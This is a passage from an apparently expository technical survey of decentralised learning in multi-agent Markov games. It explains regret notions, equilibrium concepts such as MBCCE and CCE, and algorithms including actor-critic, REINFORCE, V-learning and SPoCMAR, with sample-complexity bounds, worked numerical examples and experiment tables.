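To connect this equilibrium to learning, D'Andrea and Light define adaptive Markov coarse regret (AMCR). Let $\pi_t$ be the profile that the agents use at stage $t$. The regret after $T$ stages is

$$\frac1T\sum_{i,s}\max\Big\{0,\ \max_b\sum_{t\le T:\,s_t=s}\big[Q_i^{\pi_t}(s,b)-V_i^{\pi_t}(s)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each agent and state, AMCR measures how much the agent would have gained on average by always playing one fixed action in that state, evaluating each visit under the policy profile in use at the time. It doesn't require guessing how the other agents would have reacted to a different history, because it considers one visit at a time and assumes that all agents would then have continued with their current policies.

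AMCR can vanish while the policies keep changing. In the investment game, the agents could alternate forever between long spells of profile A and profile B. If half the visits to the bad state occur under each profile, neither agent has regret. If the policies converge and no state's share of visits vanishes, zero regret implies that the limit is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Such equilibria are hard to compute in some games, so we shouldn't generally expect the policies to settle quickly.

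If AMCR and the average change in the profile from one stage to the next both vanish, the record of states and profiles approaches the set of MBCCEs. The second condition ensures that the states occur with the right frequencies. Without it, agents could switch profiles whenever the state changed, so that each profile occurred in only one state. Keeping the profile fixed within episodes can replace the second condition.

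As an earlier section mentioned, agents can keep this regret low by combining a one-state regret rule in each state with accurate value estimates. To see why, let $e_t$ be the largest error in any agent's estimated values for $\pi_t$. The gain in the formula is a difference between two expected Q-values, and replacing each with its estimate changes it by at most $e_t$. The gain therefore changes by at most $2e_t$. If we add this up over all visits to a state and then choose the best fixed action, the result changes by at most the sum of these errors. Each stage belongs to exactly one state, so adding up over states and $N$ agents gives

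$$\Big|\text{AMCR}-\frac1T\sum_{i,s}R_{i,s}\Big|\le\frac{2N}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t,$$

where $R_{i,s}$ is agent $i$'s ordinary external regret in state $s$, calculated from the estimates. With two agents and an average error of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.04.

### Learning along a single trajectory

The first algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses them to change the policy. It learns continuously, without restarting the game, but each agent has to see the joint action. After the agents play $a$ in state $s$ and reach $s'$, each agent makes two corrections:

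$$\begin{aligned}
Q_i(s,a)&\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r_i+\gamma V_i(s')-Q_i(s,a)\big],\\
V_i(s)&\leftarrow V_i(s)+\eta\,\Big[\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid s)\,Q_i(s,(b,a_{-i}))-V_i(s)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second correction averages over the agent's own policy but uses the others' actual actions, so the agent never needs to know their policies.

For example, a driver in Chicken with a costly crash values state $G$ at 48 and yields there with probability 0.8. If the other driver yields, the driver's estimated Q-values are 49.2 for yielding and 50 for daring. The driver dares, the other yields, and the driver receives a reward of 7. The sample is $7+0.9\times 48=50.2$, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the Q-value for daring rises to 50.02. The average of the earlier Q-values under the driver's policy is $0.8\times 49.2+0.2\times 50=49.36$, so with $\eta=0.1$ the value of $G$ rises to 48.136.

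The driver also passes the scores 49.2 and 50 to a regret rule for state $G$. Agents may use different rules, but each rule's external regret must grow more slowly than the number of visits, and its policy must change by at most a constant times $n^{-c}$ on the $n$th visit. Several standard rules qualify, including Hedge, which gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total score. The step size for updating a value entry is proportional to $n^{-b}$, where $n$ counts updates of that entry and $1/2<b<c<1$.

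The values therefore move faster than the policies, the reverse of the order in CNRQ and the own-payoff loop. CNRQ's proof needed its slow Q-values to converge while the set of equilibria, which can jump, changed with them. Here, the fast values only have to follow the current policy, and the slow policies don't have to converge. A fixed policy has exactly one correct set of values, and a slight change in the policy changes those values only slightly.

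At stage $t$, each agent explores with probability $1/\log(e+t)$, where $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. This probability falls slowly and is still 7% after a million stages. The game must also be irreducible, meaning that the agents can get from any state to any other if they all randomise uniformly. Chicken with a costly crash and the fishing game both satisfy this condition. D'Andrea and Light prove that, under these conditions, the value errors and AMCR go to zero with probability one.

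The proof divides time into blocks and compares the learned values with those of the policy at the start of each block. A block must be long enough for every table entry to receive a substantial correction, but short enough that the policy hardly changes. Over each block, the error is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1, and policy changes, noise and exploration add a small amount. If the factor is 0.9 and the additions total 0.001 per block, the error eventually falls to about 0.01. The error goes to zero as the additions go to zero.

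With $b=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, a block after a million stages would have about 4,000 stages if every entry received regular updates, and the policy would change by about 0.016. But updating some entries requires the agents to explore together. In Chicken, the proof's worst-case allowance makes the block about 44,000 times as long, far longer than the million stages played so far. The guarantee therefore applies only much later, although the algorithm may work well before then.

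The proved rate is also slow. Let $d$ be the largest number of transitions needed to get from one state to another. With a faster exploration schedule, the expected AMCR falls at least as fast as $T^{-r}$ for any

$$r<\frac{1}{2N(d+1)+4}.$$

In Chicken, $N=2$ and $d=1$, so $r$ must be below 1/12. Halving the bound therefore takes more than 4,096 times as many stages, and with ten agents it takes more than 17 trillion times as many. D'Andrea and Light raise the limit on $r$ to 1/10 for the investment game, and leave open whether a sharper general bound is possible.

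### Learning from own payoffs in episodes

In the second algorithm, each agent learns from its own payoffs. The agents play in episodes that end after each stage with probability $1-\gamma$, so the expected total reward in an episode equals the discounted return. All policies stay fixed during an episode.

Let $p_i(a\mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ including exploration at rate $\varepsilon$, and let $n_i(s,a)$ be how often the agent played $a$ in state $s$ during the episode. At the end, the agent calculates

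$$G_i(s,a)=(\text{total reward})\times(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n_i(s,a)}{p_i(a\mid s)}.$$

It adds a small multiple of these numbers to its policy and then moves the result to the nearest valid probabilities. This is a version of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method.

Suppose a driver yields with probability 0.8 and dares with probability 0.2. In a short episode, the driver yields, dares and yields in $G$, earning $6+7+6=19$. Ignoring the factor $1-\varepsilon$, the numbers are $19\times 2/0.8=47.5$ for yielding and $19\times 1/0.2=95$ for daring. With a step of 0.001, the probabilities become 0.8475 and 0.295. These sum to more than 1, so the driver subtracts 0.07125 from each, leaving about 0.776 and 0.224.

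The total reward includes rewards from before the action, but dividing by $p_i(a\mid s)$ makes those earlier rewards add the same expected amount for every action, which doesn't change the nearest valid probabilities. The rewards from that stage onward average to the action's Q-value. So on average the agent follows the correct Q-values without storing any value estimates.

In episode $k$, the exploration probability is $(k+1)^{-1/3}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per agent, D'Andrea and Light prove that the expected AMCR after $E$ episodes is at most

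$$\frac{C\,N A^{3/2}\sqrt{S}}{1-\gamma}\,E^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the game. Halving this bound takes eight times as many episodes, however many agents there are. AMCR also goes to zero with probability one, and the proof needs no condition on the transitions.

For a fixed discount factor, the learners therefore reach an approximate MBCCE in a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the game, although the approximation gives little weight to rarely visited states. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Yorulmaz and colleagues. Their result also concerns lists of profiles in which agents randomise independently, but their agents may deviate for the whole game and let their actions depend on the game's history, which makes the equilibrium harder to reach.

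The main practical obstacle is that the agents need common episodes. A fishery can't reset its stock every few years, and the fleets may not agree on when to change their policies. Neither algorithm learns from own-payoff feedback along a single trajectory.

### Can the prediction be narrower?

In the investment game, MBCCE allows a wide range of behaviour. The learning results rely on two properties, low regret in each state and accurate values, and a converse theorem shows that these alone can't narrow the set of equilibria. For any MBCCE, D'Andrea and Light construct learning algorithms with both properties whose record of play converges to exactly that equilibrium. In continuing play, the construction also needs the irreducibility condition and policies that change slowly on average.

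As in Monnot and Piliouras's construction for one-state games, the agents agree in advance on a sequence of profiles. In the continuing version, cycle $m$ begins with random play until the agents reach a chosen state. They then follow the next profile on their list for $m$ stages. After 1,000 cycles, they have spent 500,500 stages following the list. The share of time spent on random play shrinks toward zero as the cycles lengthen. The agents also use a few prescribed actions to learn the rewards and transitions, so their value estimates become accurate.

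Nobody would normally learn this way, and play under a particular algorithm, such as the policy-gradient method, may approach a much smaller set. Predicting that set would require studying the algorithm's dynamics.

### When each agent is small

An MBCCE becomes an approximate stationary CCE if no agent has much influence on the next state. In each state, the stationary policy draws joint actions with the frequencies at which the agents played them there. This averaging changes the value of later play, because the average policy differs from each of the profiles that produced it. But later play affects an agent's gain from deviating only through the deviation's effect on the next state, so if that effect is small, the change in values makes little difference to the gain.

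D'Andrea and Light apply this to transition-aggregative games, where the next state depends smoothly on a weighted average of the agents' actions, but rewards can depend on the joint action in any way. With $N$ equally weighted agents, the largest gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The result holds for the actor-critic method under its usual conditions, and for the policy-gradient method if episodes can start in every state.

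For example, suppose many boats share a fish stock that is either good or degraded. The more the boats fish on average, the more likely the stock is to degrade and the less likely it is to recover. If $L$ is the largest effect of average fishing on either probability and both probabilities stay between $p$ and $1-p$, the bound on the gain per stage is

$$\frac{2\gamma L}{N\,[1-\gamma(1-2p)]}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $L=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, the bound is about $3.2/N$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no boat in a fleet of 100 can gain more than about 0.032 per stage by committing to another policy. With two boats, the bound is about 1.6, which is uninformative because no boat could gain more than 1 per stage anyway.

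This doesn't conflict with the hardness results for stationary CCE, which concern two-player games. Those results include the single-controller result in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026).

MBCCE can also guarantee good total payoffs. Consider the payoff each agent would get by switching alone to its part of the best joint action, and suppose that in each state these payoffs sum to at least $\lambda$ times the best total minus $\kappa$ times the current total. If later play didn't matter, no agent could gain on average from its switch in equilibrium, so the current total would be at least $\lambda/(1+\kappa)$ times the best, or half when $\lambda=\kappa=1$. Hartline and colleagues use a similar argument for auctions. When actions affect the next state, the guarantee is lower by an additional amount, which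 is small per agent in the fishing example with many boats.

However, the guarantee compares payoffs only with the best payoffs available in the states that play visits. Boats that have degraded the fish stock could be doing as well as possible in that state, even though fishing less would have kept the stock good.

### The cost of testing one action at a time

For a single stationary policy, the one-shot deviation principle ensures that an agent that can't gain from one departure can't gain from many. This fails for a lottery over profiles. In the investment game, committing to invest once in the bad state changes agent 1's return by +1/26 under profile A and −1/26 under profile B, which cancel out. But suppose agent 1 invests on every visit. Counting later visits at their discounted weight, it visits the bad state 3 times under A and only 2.37 times under B, where agent 2's investments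 help them leave. The average gain is

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{3}{26}-\frac{2.37}{26}\Big)\approx 0.012.$$

This gain is small compared with agent 1's average return of 0.96 from the bad state, but it means that the lottery isn't an equilibrium against changes of whole policies. An agent that knew which profile was in use could gain more, 0.058 on average, by always investing under A and never under B. Agents can learn about the profile from play, because if agent 1 doesn't invest and the good state still arrives, agent 2 must have invested.

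*Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) makes a similar distinction for multi-step games. It compares a driver who ignores the recommended route at a single intersection with a driver who ignores it for the rest of the trip. MBCCE guarantees only that the first driver gains nothing by deviating.

It is reasonable to assume that the current profile will continue for a short period, because the learners' policies eventually change very little within a few dozen stages. The assumption is less reasonable for an agent that deviates from the profile for thousands of stages, since the others will learn from its behaviour and adapt. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) notes that even in one-state games, a strategic opponent can manipulate learners that minimise only external regret.

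MBCCE is also coarse, so it allows recommendations that an agent would reject after hearing them, such as the three ties in rock-paper-scissors.

A stronger version would use swap regret. The bound on value errors would work the same way, because swap regret, which considers replacing each action with another, still compares two expected Q-values. But a proof for the actor-critic method would also need a swap-regret rule whose policy changes slowly. Original regret matching doesn't qualify, because its probabilities jump whenever the agent changes its action. Low swap regret also takes longer to achieve. With $n$ actions, the guaranteed regret after $T$ rounds is on the order of $\sqrt{nT}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt{T\log n}$ for external regret.

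D'Andrea and Light don't prove a swap-regret result. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) presented an algorithm for games with a last stage. The algorithm has low swap regret when every agent uses it. But D'Andrea and Light, who cite a version corrected in June 2025, say that this guarantee needs an extra condition on the policies that arise during learning. Yorulmaz and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering games in which agents can affect each other's costs but not the transitions, which would exclude the fishing game and Chicken with a costly crash.

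## How many observations do own-payoff learners need?

D'Andrea and Light's learners approach an equilibrium that rules out only gains from single-stage deviations, but other own-payoff methods rule out gains from changing a whole policy. If the agents can share random numbers, the number of episodes these methods need grows polynomially with the size of the game. Without shared random numbers, the best bound for general games grows exponentially with the number of stages.

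### Working backward from the last stage

Most methods with a known number of episodes give the game a last stage $H$, because a known last stage removes the circularity of values depending on play and play depending on values. Agents keep a separate value estimate $V_h(s)$ for each stage $h$.

At the last stage, $H$, each agent runs a regret rule in every state and estimates the state's value by averaging the payoffs it has earned there. This average is meaningful even if play doesn't converge. Once the estimates for stage $H$ are accurate, they provide a reliable target for stage $H-1$, and the same process continues back to the first stage.

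### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, turn this idea into a simple rule that needs only own-payoff feedback. For every stage and state, each agent stores a value estimate, a visit count and its action probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every estimate starts at the highest possible value, $H+1-h$. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at stage $h$, the agent draws an action, receives $r$, observes the next state $s'$ and makes the correction

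$$\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big],\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

It then sets $V_h(s)$ to $\tilde V_h(s)$ or $H+1-h$, whichever is smaller. This is a Bellman update with a bonus $\beta_t$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. The bonus and the high starting values keep the value estimates of rarely visited states high, so agents explore them.

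Finally, the agent passes the loss

$$\frac{H-r-V_{h+1}(s')}{H}$$

to a bandit rule for that stage and state. A bandit rule is a regret rule that learns only from the payoff of the action it chose. It returns the action probabilities for the next visit.

For example, in Chicken with a costly crash over ten stages and payoffs divided by 7, suppose a driver has $\tilde V_6(G)=3.9$ and $V_7(G)=3.2$ on the 100th visit to $G$ at stage 6. The driver dares, the other yields, and the reward is 1. With a bonus of 0.3, the sample is $1+3.2+0.3=4.5$. The step size is $11/110=0.1$, so $\tilde V_6(G)$ rises to 3.96. The bandit rule receives a loss of $(10-1-3.2)/10=0.58$. After a crash, with $V_7(B)=2.4$, the loss would have been 0.76.

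A plain average would use a step of 0.01 on this visit. The larger steps reduce the weight on early samples, which relied on poor estimates of later values. With ten stages and many visits, the first half of the visits gets only about 0.05% of the weight.

### Replaying the past under a shared seed

After training for $K$ episodes, the agents don't simply keep their latest policies. They use an output policy that replays their history:

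1. Draw an episode number $k$ between 1 and $K$ at random.
2. At the current stage and state, find all visits that took place before episode $k$. Draw one of them, using the weights from the value update.
3. Play with the action probabilities from that visit, and set $k$ to the number of its episode.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at the next stage.

Each agent does this with its own records and a shared random seed, so they all pick the same past visit. If they picked separately, their actions would lose some of their correlation, as can happen in QnR's final draw.

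Step 3 is necessary because the value of a past visit depends on how the agents were playing later stages at that time. To obtain that value, the replay has to continue with policies from before the episode in which the visit occurred.

Each agent has to store its past policies, which take up about 2.5 billion probabilities per agent after 50 million episodes with ten stages and five actions. The output policy also depends on earlier states and draws, so it isn't a Markov policy.

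Jin and colleagues prove that the output policy is an approximate CCE, and an approximate CE if the bandit rule has low swap regret. In two-agent zero-sum games, the agents can draw their visits separately, and their output policies still form an approximate Nash equilibrium. These guarantees cover only the output policies, and Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that V-learning has no regret guarantee during training.

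### Why the joint action set doesn't matter

Let $A$ be the largest number of actions any agent has, and $S$ the number of states. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a good bandit rule has an average regret of about $\sqrt{HA/t}$ under V-learning's weights after $t$ visits to a state. The factor $H$ appears because the weights fall mostly on roughly the latest $1/H$ of the visits. The bound holds however the other agents affect the losses, and it doesn't depend on how many agents there are.

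Returns can be as large as $H$, which raises the regret to about $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$. If $K$ episodes are spread evenly over the states, each state gets $K/S$ visits at each stage. Adding up the errors from $H$ stages gives

$$H\sqrt{\frac{H^3AS}{K}}=\sqrt{\frac{H^5SA}{K}}.$$

Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. All the agents learn from the same episodes, so adding agents increases only a logarithmic factor. Swap regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt A$, so reaching a CE takes about $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

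Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, combine V-learning with another bandit rule, a stabilised form of online mirror descent. Jin and colleagues report that the resulting CCE bound and a CE bound by Song, Mei and Bai are each larger than their own by a factor of $H$. Both guarantees also apply to an output policy.

### SPoCMAR

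SPoCMAR, the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues, learns a CCE whose recommendations depend only on the stage and the current state. It works through the stages from last to first.

To learn stage $h$, the agents reach it by following joint policies saved earlier. They then choose their actions with fresh bandit rules, and their payoff is the reward plus the value already computed for the next stage. The recorded frequencies of joint actions become the recommendations for stage $h$, and the average payoff becomes its value. The agents then move to stage $h-1$.

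The agents give a state the highest possible value until they have a policy that reaches it often enough. After each pass through all the stages, they test how often the new joint policy reaches each state. If it reaches new states often enough, they save the policy and start another pass. Otherwise, they stop and output it.

V-learning needs a shared random seed only after training, but SPoCMAR also needs shared random bits during training. Its saved policies are correlated, so the agents use a shared random number to pick a past visit, and each repeats the action it took on that visit. The agents send no messages and see only the states and their own actions and rewards. As with V-learning, the guarantee covers only the output policy.

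The table compares bounds for ten agents with five actions each, 100 states and ten stages. Total rewards lie between 0 and 10, and the allowed error is 1. The last row shows a centralised method that Jin and colleagues use as a baseline. Its bound grows with the number of joint actions, $\prod_i A_i$.

| Method | Equilibrium | Order of the bound | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | CCE | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{7}$ |
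| V-learning with swap regret | CE | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5\times10^{8}$ |
| SPoCMAR | Markov CCE | $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | $5\times10^{16}$ |
| Joint-action method | CCE or CE | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $9.8\times10^{14}$ |

These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for rough comparisons. SPoCMAR gives simpler recommendations, but its bound is a billion times V-learning's and, in this example, even larger than the joint-action bound. The joint-action bound grows fivefold with each additional agent, however, and is the larger of the two from 13 agents onward. Any method needs at least about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is 500,000 here, so V-learning's bound is within a factor of 100 of the best possible.

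For discounted games, Daskalakis and colleagues give a bound of about

$$\frac{S^3A}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, with values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Even Chicken with a costly crash, which has two states and two actions, would need about $1.6\times10^{14}$ episodes for an error of 0.1 when $\gamma=0.9$.

### Learning without shared randomness

The September 2026 theorems of Yorulmaz and colleagues cover agents that never share random numbers. The theorems bound the regret of the policies the agents actually play, even against history-dependent alternatives, so the average of these policies is an approximate CCE.

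With full feedback, each agent sees the exact Q-values of its own actions after every episode and uses them as a forecast for the next one, which limits its regret if the Q-values change slowly. After $T$ episodes, the average regret is at most of the order of

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}.$$

The exponent depends on $H$ because early stages must learn more slowly than later ones, as an earlier section explained. Let $\eta_h$ be the step size for stage $h$. Ignoring constants, the average regret from that stage is at most

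$$\frac{1}{T\eta_h}+\sum_{l<h}\frac{\eta_l}{\eta_h}+\eta_h\,\eta_H^2.$$

The first term is large if the agent learns too slowly. The second is large if earlier stages change quickly compared with stage $h$. The third comes from changes in the Q-values. To keep the second term small, each stage must learn much more slowly than the next, but if the earliest stage learns too slowly, the first term becomes large. With more stages, neighbouring stages must therefore learn at more similar speeds.

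Yorulmaz and colleagues balance the three terms by choosing

$$\eta_h=\eta_0\,T^{-\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}}.$$

With ten stages and a million episodes, the step size is $0.64\,\eta_0$ at the last stage and about $0.000004\,\eta_0$ at the first. Learning at each stage is 3.8 times slower than at the next.

Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22 episodes with one stage and about $2\times10^{10}$ with ten. With the constants included, the bound for two agents with two actions each is about 3,000 episodes with one stage and more than $10^{56}$ with ten, even with the best choice of $\eta_0$.

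### Why discounting helps

Yorulmaz and colleagues truncate a discounted game after $L$ stages and let the agents choose at random afterwards. With costs between 0 and 1, the later stages contribute at most $\varepsilon/2$ if

$$L=\left\lceil\frac{\log\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}}{\log(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 51 stages. Halving the error adds only six or seven more, however long the original game is.

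The bound on the number of episodes is about $(2/\varepsilon)^{L+1/3}$, again ignoring constants. The exponent grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because $L$ does, which makes the bound quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ but much more slowly than an exponential function of $1/\varepsilon$. This is close to the computational limit for separate learners described earlier, but it is still far from practical, at about $6\times10^{66}$ episodes in this example.

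### When agents see only their own payoffs

With own-payoff feedback, the agents estimate their Q-values over blocks of episodes with fixed policies. Every agent plays each of its actions with probability at least $\zeta$ divided by its number of actions. The theorem requires reachability, which means that if all agents explore at least this much, every state occurs with probability at least some $\kappa>0$ at every stage where it is possible.

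The number of episodes per block grows in proportion to $1/\kappa$, which can be very large when agents have to explore at the same time. In Chicken with a costly crash, the drivers reach the garage only if both dare. For ten stages and an error of 0.1, the theorem sets $\zeta=0.000125$. If the drivers yield except when exploring, they reach the garage at the second stage with probability $(\zeta/2)^2$, or about one in 256 million.

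The error shrinks with the number of blocks at the same rate as before, $-3/(3H+1)$. The guarantee again applies to the average of the policies played, and it holds with high probability.

Yorulmaz and colleagues tested both versions on four small games:

- **Battle of the sexes:** two agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, over two stages.
- **Routing:** two agents choose routes that become congested if they choose the same one, over three stages.
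- **Public goods:** three agents decide whether to contribute, over two stages.
- **Transition trap:** two agents can take shortcuts that are cheap now but make a costly state more likely, over three stages.

The full-feedback version ran for 1,000 episodes. The own-payoff version ran 20 times, with 1,000 blocks of 500 episodes in each run and $\zeta=0.05$. The largest gain from deviating fell in all four games under both kinds of feedback.

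These results show that the method can work with much less data than the theorem requires. For a two-stage game with two agents, two actions and $\kappa=0.05$, the theorem requires more than 100 billion episodes per block to reach an error of 0.1. But every state in the test games occurs with probability at least 0.05 whatever the agents do, so exploration was easy. The games also had at most three stages, so the experiments couldn't test how quickly the difficulty grows with $H$.

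Another experiment used a discounted zero-sum game with two states, 20 stages, $\gamma=0.9$ and nine actions on a grid. The average value of play quickly approached the known equilibrium value within 1,000 episodes. Based on the general bound, one would expect little progress, since $1{,}000^{-3/61}$ is still 0.71. However, this experiment had full feedback and measured only the value, and zero-sum games are easier than general ones.

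### Observing the total of everyone's actions

Many games are aggregative, meaning that an agent's reward depends on the others only through a total, such as the total demand for electricity. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) adapts V-learning to these games by grouping the visits to each state into batches. Agents revise their policies on every visit but their value estimates only at the end of a batch, so later values stay fixed while they learn. The batches grow over time, and faster when the total fluctuates more.

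The bound is again about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a CCE, so using the total this way doesn't improve the worst-case order of V-learning's bound. The bound applies to an output policy that the players replay using a shared seed.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, November 2026) uses the total to learn more from each visit. Its agents know their own reward functions, which is more than own-payoff feedback provides. A household that used 3 kWh can therefore calculate what it would have earned with 2 or 4. It still doesn't know which state would have followed, so it has to estimate the future part of the loss from the actions it took. The agents also use past totals to forecast the rewards of their actions on the next visit.

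The bounds for an output policy are still of order $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ for a CCE and $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a CE. But once a batch is long enough, the bound on its error is strictly smaller with the total than without it. If the agents can also predict future values accurately, a modified version removes the factor $\sqrt A$ from this error.

Mu and colleagues simulated ten households with solar panels and a shared battery. In each of five periods, a household chose to use 2, 3 or 4 kWh. The state consisted of the public renewable output and the battery level. The price rose with total demand, so households could work out the total from it. All the V-learning variants trained for 20,000 episodes with the same five random seeds.

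The table gives the average reward per household and the most that any household could gain by deviating from the final policies. The gains are calculated from rewards scaled between 0 and 1 in each period.

| Method | Reward (yuan) | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| With aggregate feedback | 12.87 | 0.332 |
| V-learning in batches | 12.85 | 0.364 |
| V-learning with adaptive batches | 12.87 | 0.358 |
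| New method without aggregate feedback | 12.77 | 0.372 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 14.63 | 0.812 |
| Following renewable output | 13.00 | 1.678 |
| Maximising the current period's reward | 12.67 | 1.053 |

Aggregate feedback reduced the possible gain by about 9% compared with ordinary V-learning in batches. Adaptive batch lengths made little difference on their own. Independent deep Q-learning earned the households more, but left them with a much stronger incentive to deviate.

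The comparison uses the policies at the end of training, which the theorem doesn't cover. For the new method's output policy, the largest gain was only 0.138. Mu and colleagues don't report this figure for the other methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether aggregate feedback improves the output policy. But it suggests that the bound is pessimistic. With 39 states per period, even ignoring constants, the formula gives about 19 million episodes for an error of 0.138, roughly a thousand times as many as the simulation used.

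### When every agent controls its own state

Learning also becomes easier if the agents affect each other's rewards but not each other's states. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games in which each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on its current state and action. For example, robots might move independently but receive lower rewards when they meet. Each agent sees only its own state, action and reward.

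In such a game, an agent considering a different policy doesn't have to guess how the others would have affected the states it visited. Under stationary policies, the long-run frequency of a joint state and action is the product of the agents' separate frequencies. Each agent's average reward is therefore linear in the share of time it spends on each of its own state-action pairs. The agents can treat these shares as their choices in a one-stage game.

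An agent doesn't know in advance which shares are possible, because it has to learn its transition probabilities. It keeps a set of plausible probabilities and revises this set only when the number of visits to a state-action pair reaches the next power of two. It adjusts its policy at every stage, without episodes, restarts or coordination with other agents.

If the agents keep reaching all of their own states and the effect of the starting state fades quickly enough, the average regret after $T$ stages is of the order of $T^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many stages. The bound depends on how long an agent takes to visit all of its own states, not on how long the group takes to visit every combination of states. For example, if ten agents have five states each, each agent has to explore only its own five states rather than all 9,765,625 joint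 states.

Etesami's guarantee applies to the record of actual play, not to an output policy. The record approaches a CCE for long-run average rewards, in which an agent's alternatives are fixed stationary policies. This requirement is weaker than that of Yorulmaz and colleagues, who allow history-dependent alternatives. The theorem does not cover the fishing game or Chicken with a costly crash, because in both games the agents share a state that all of them can change.
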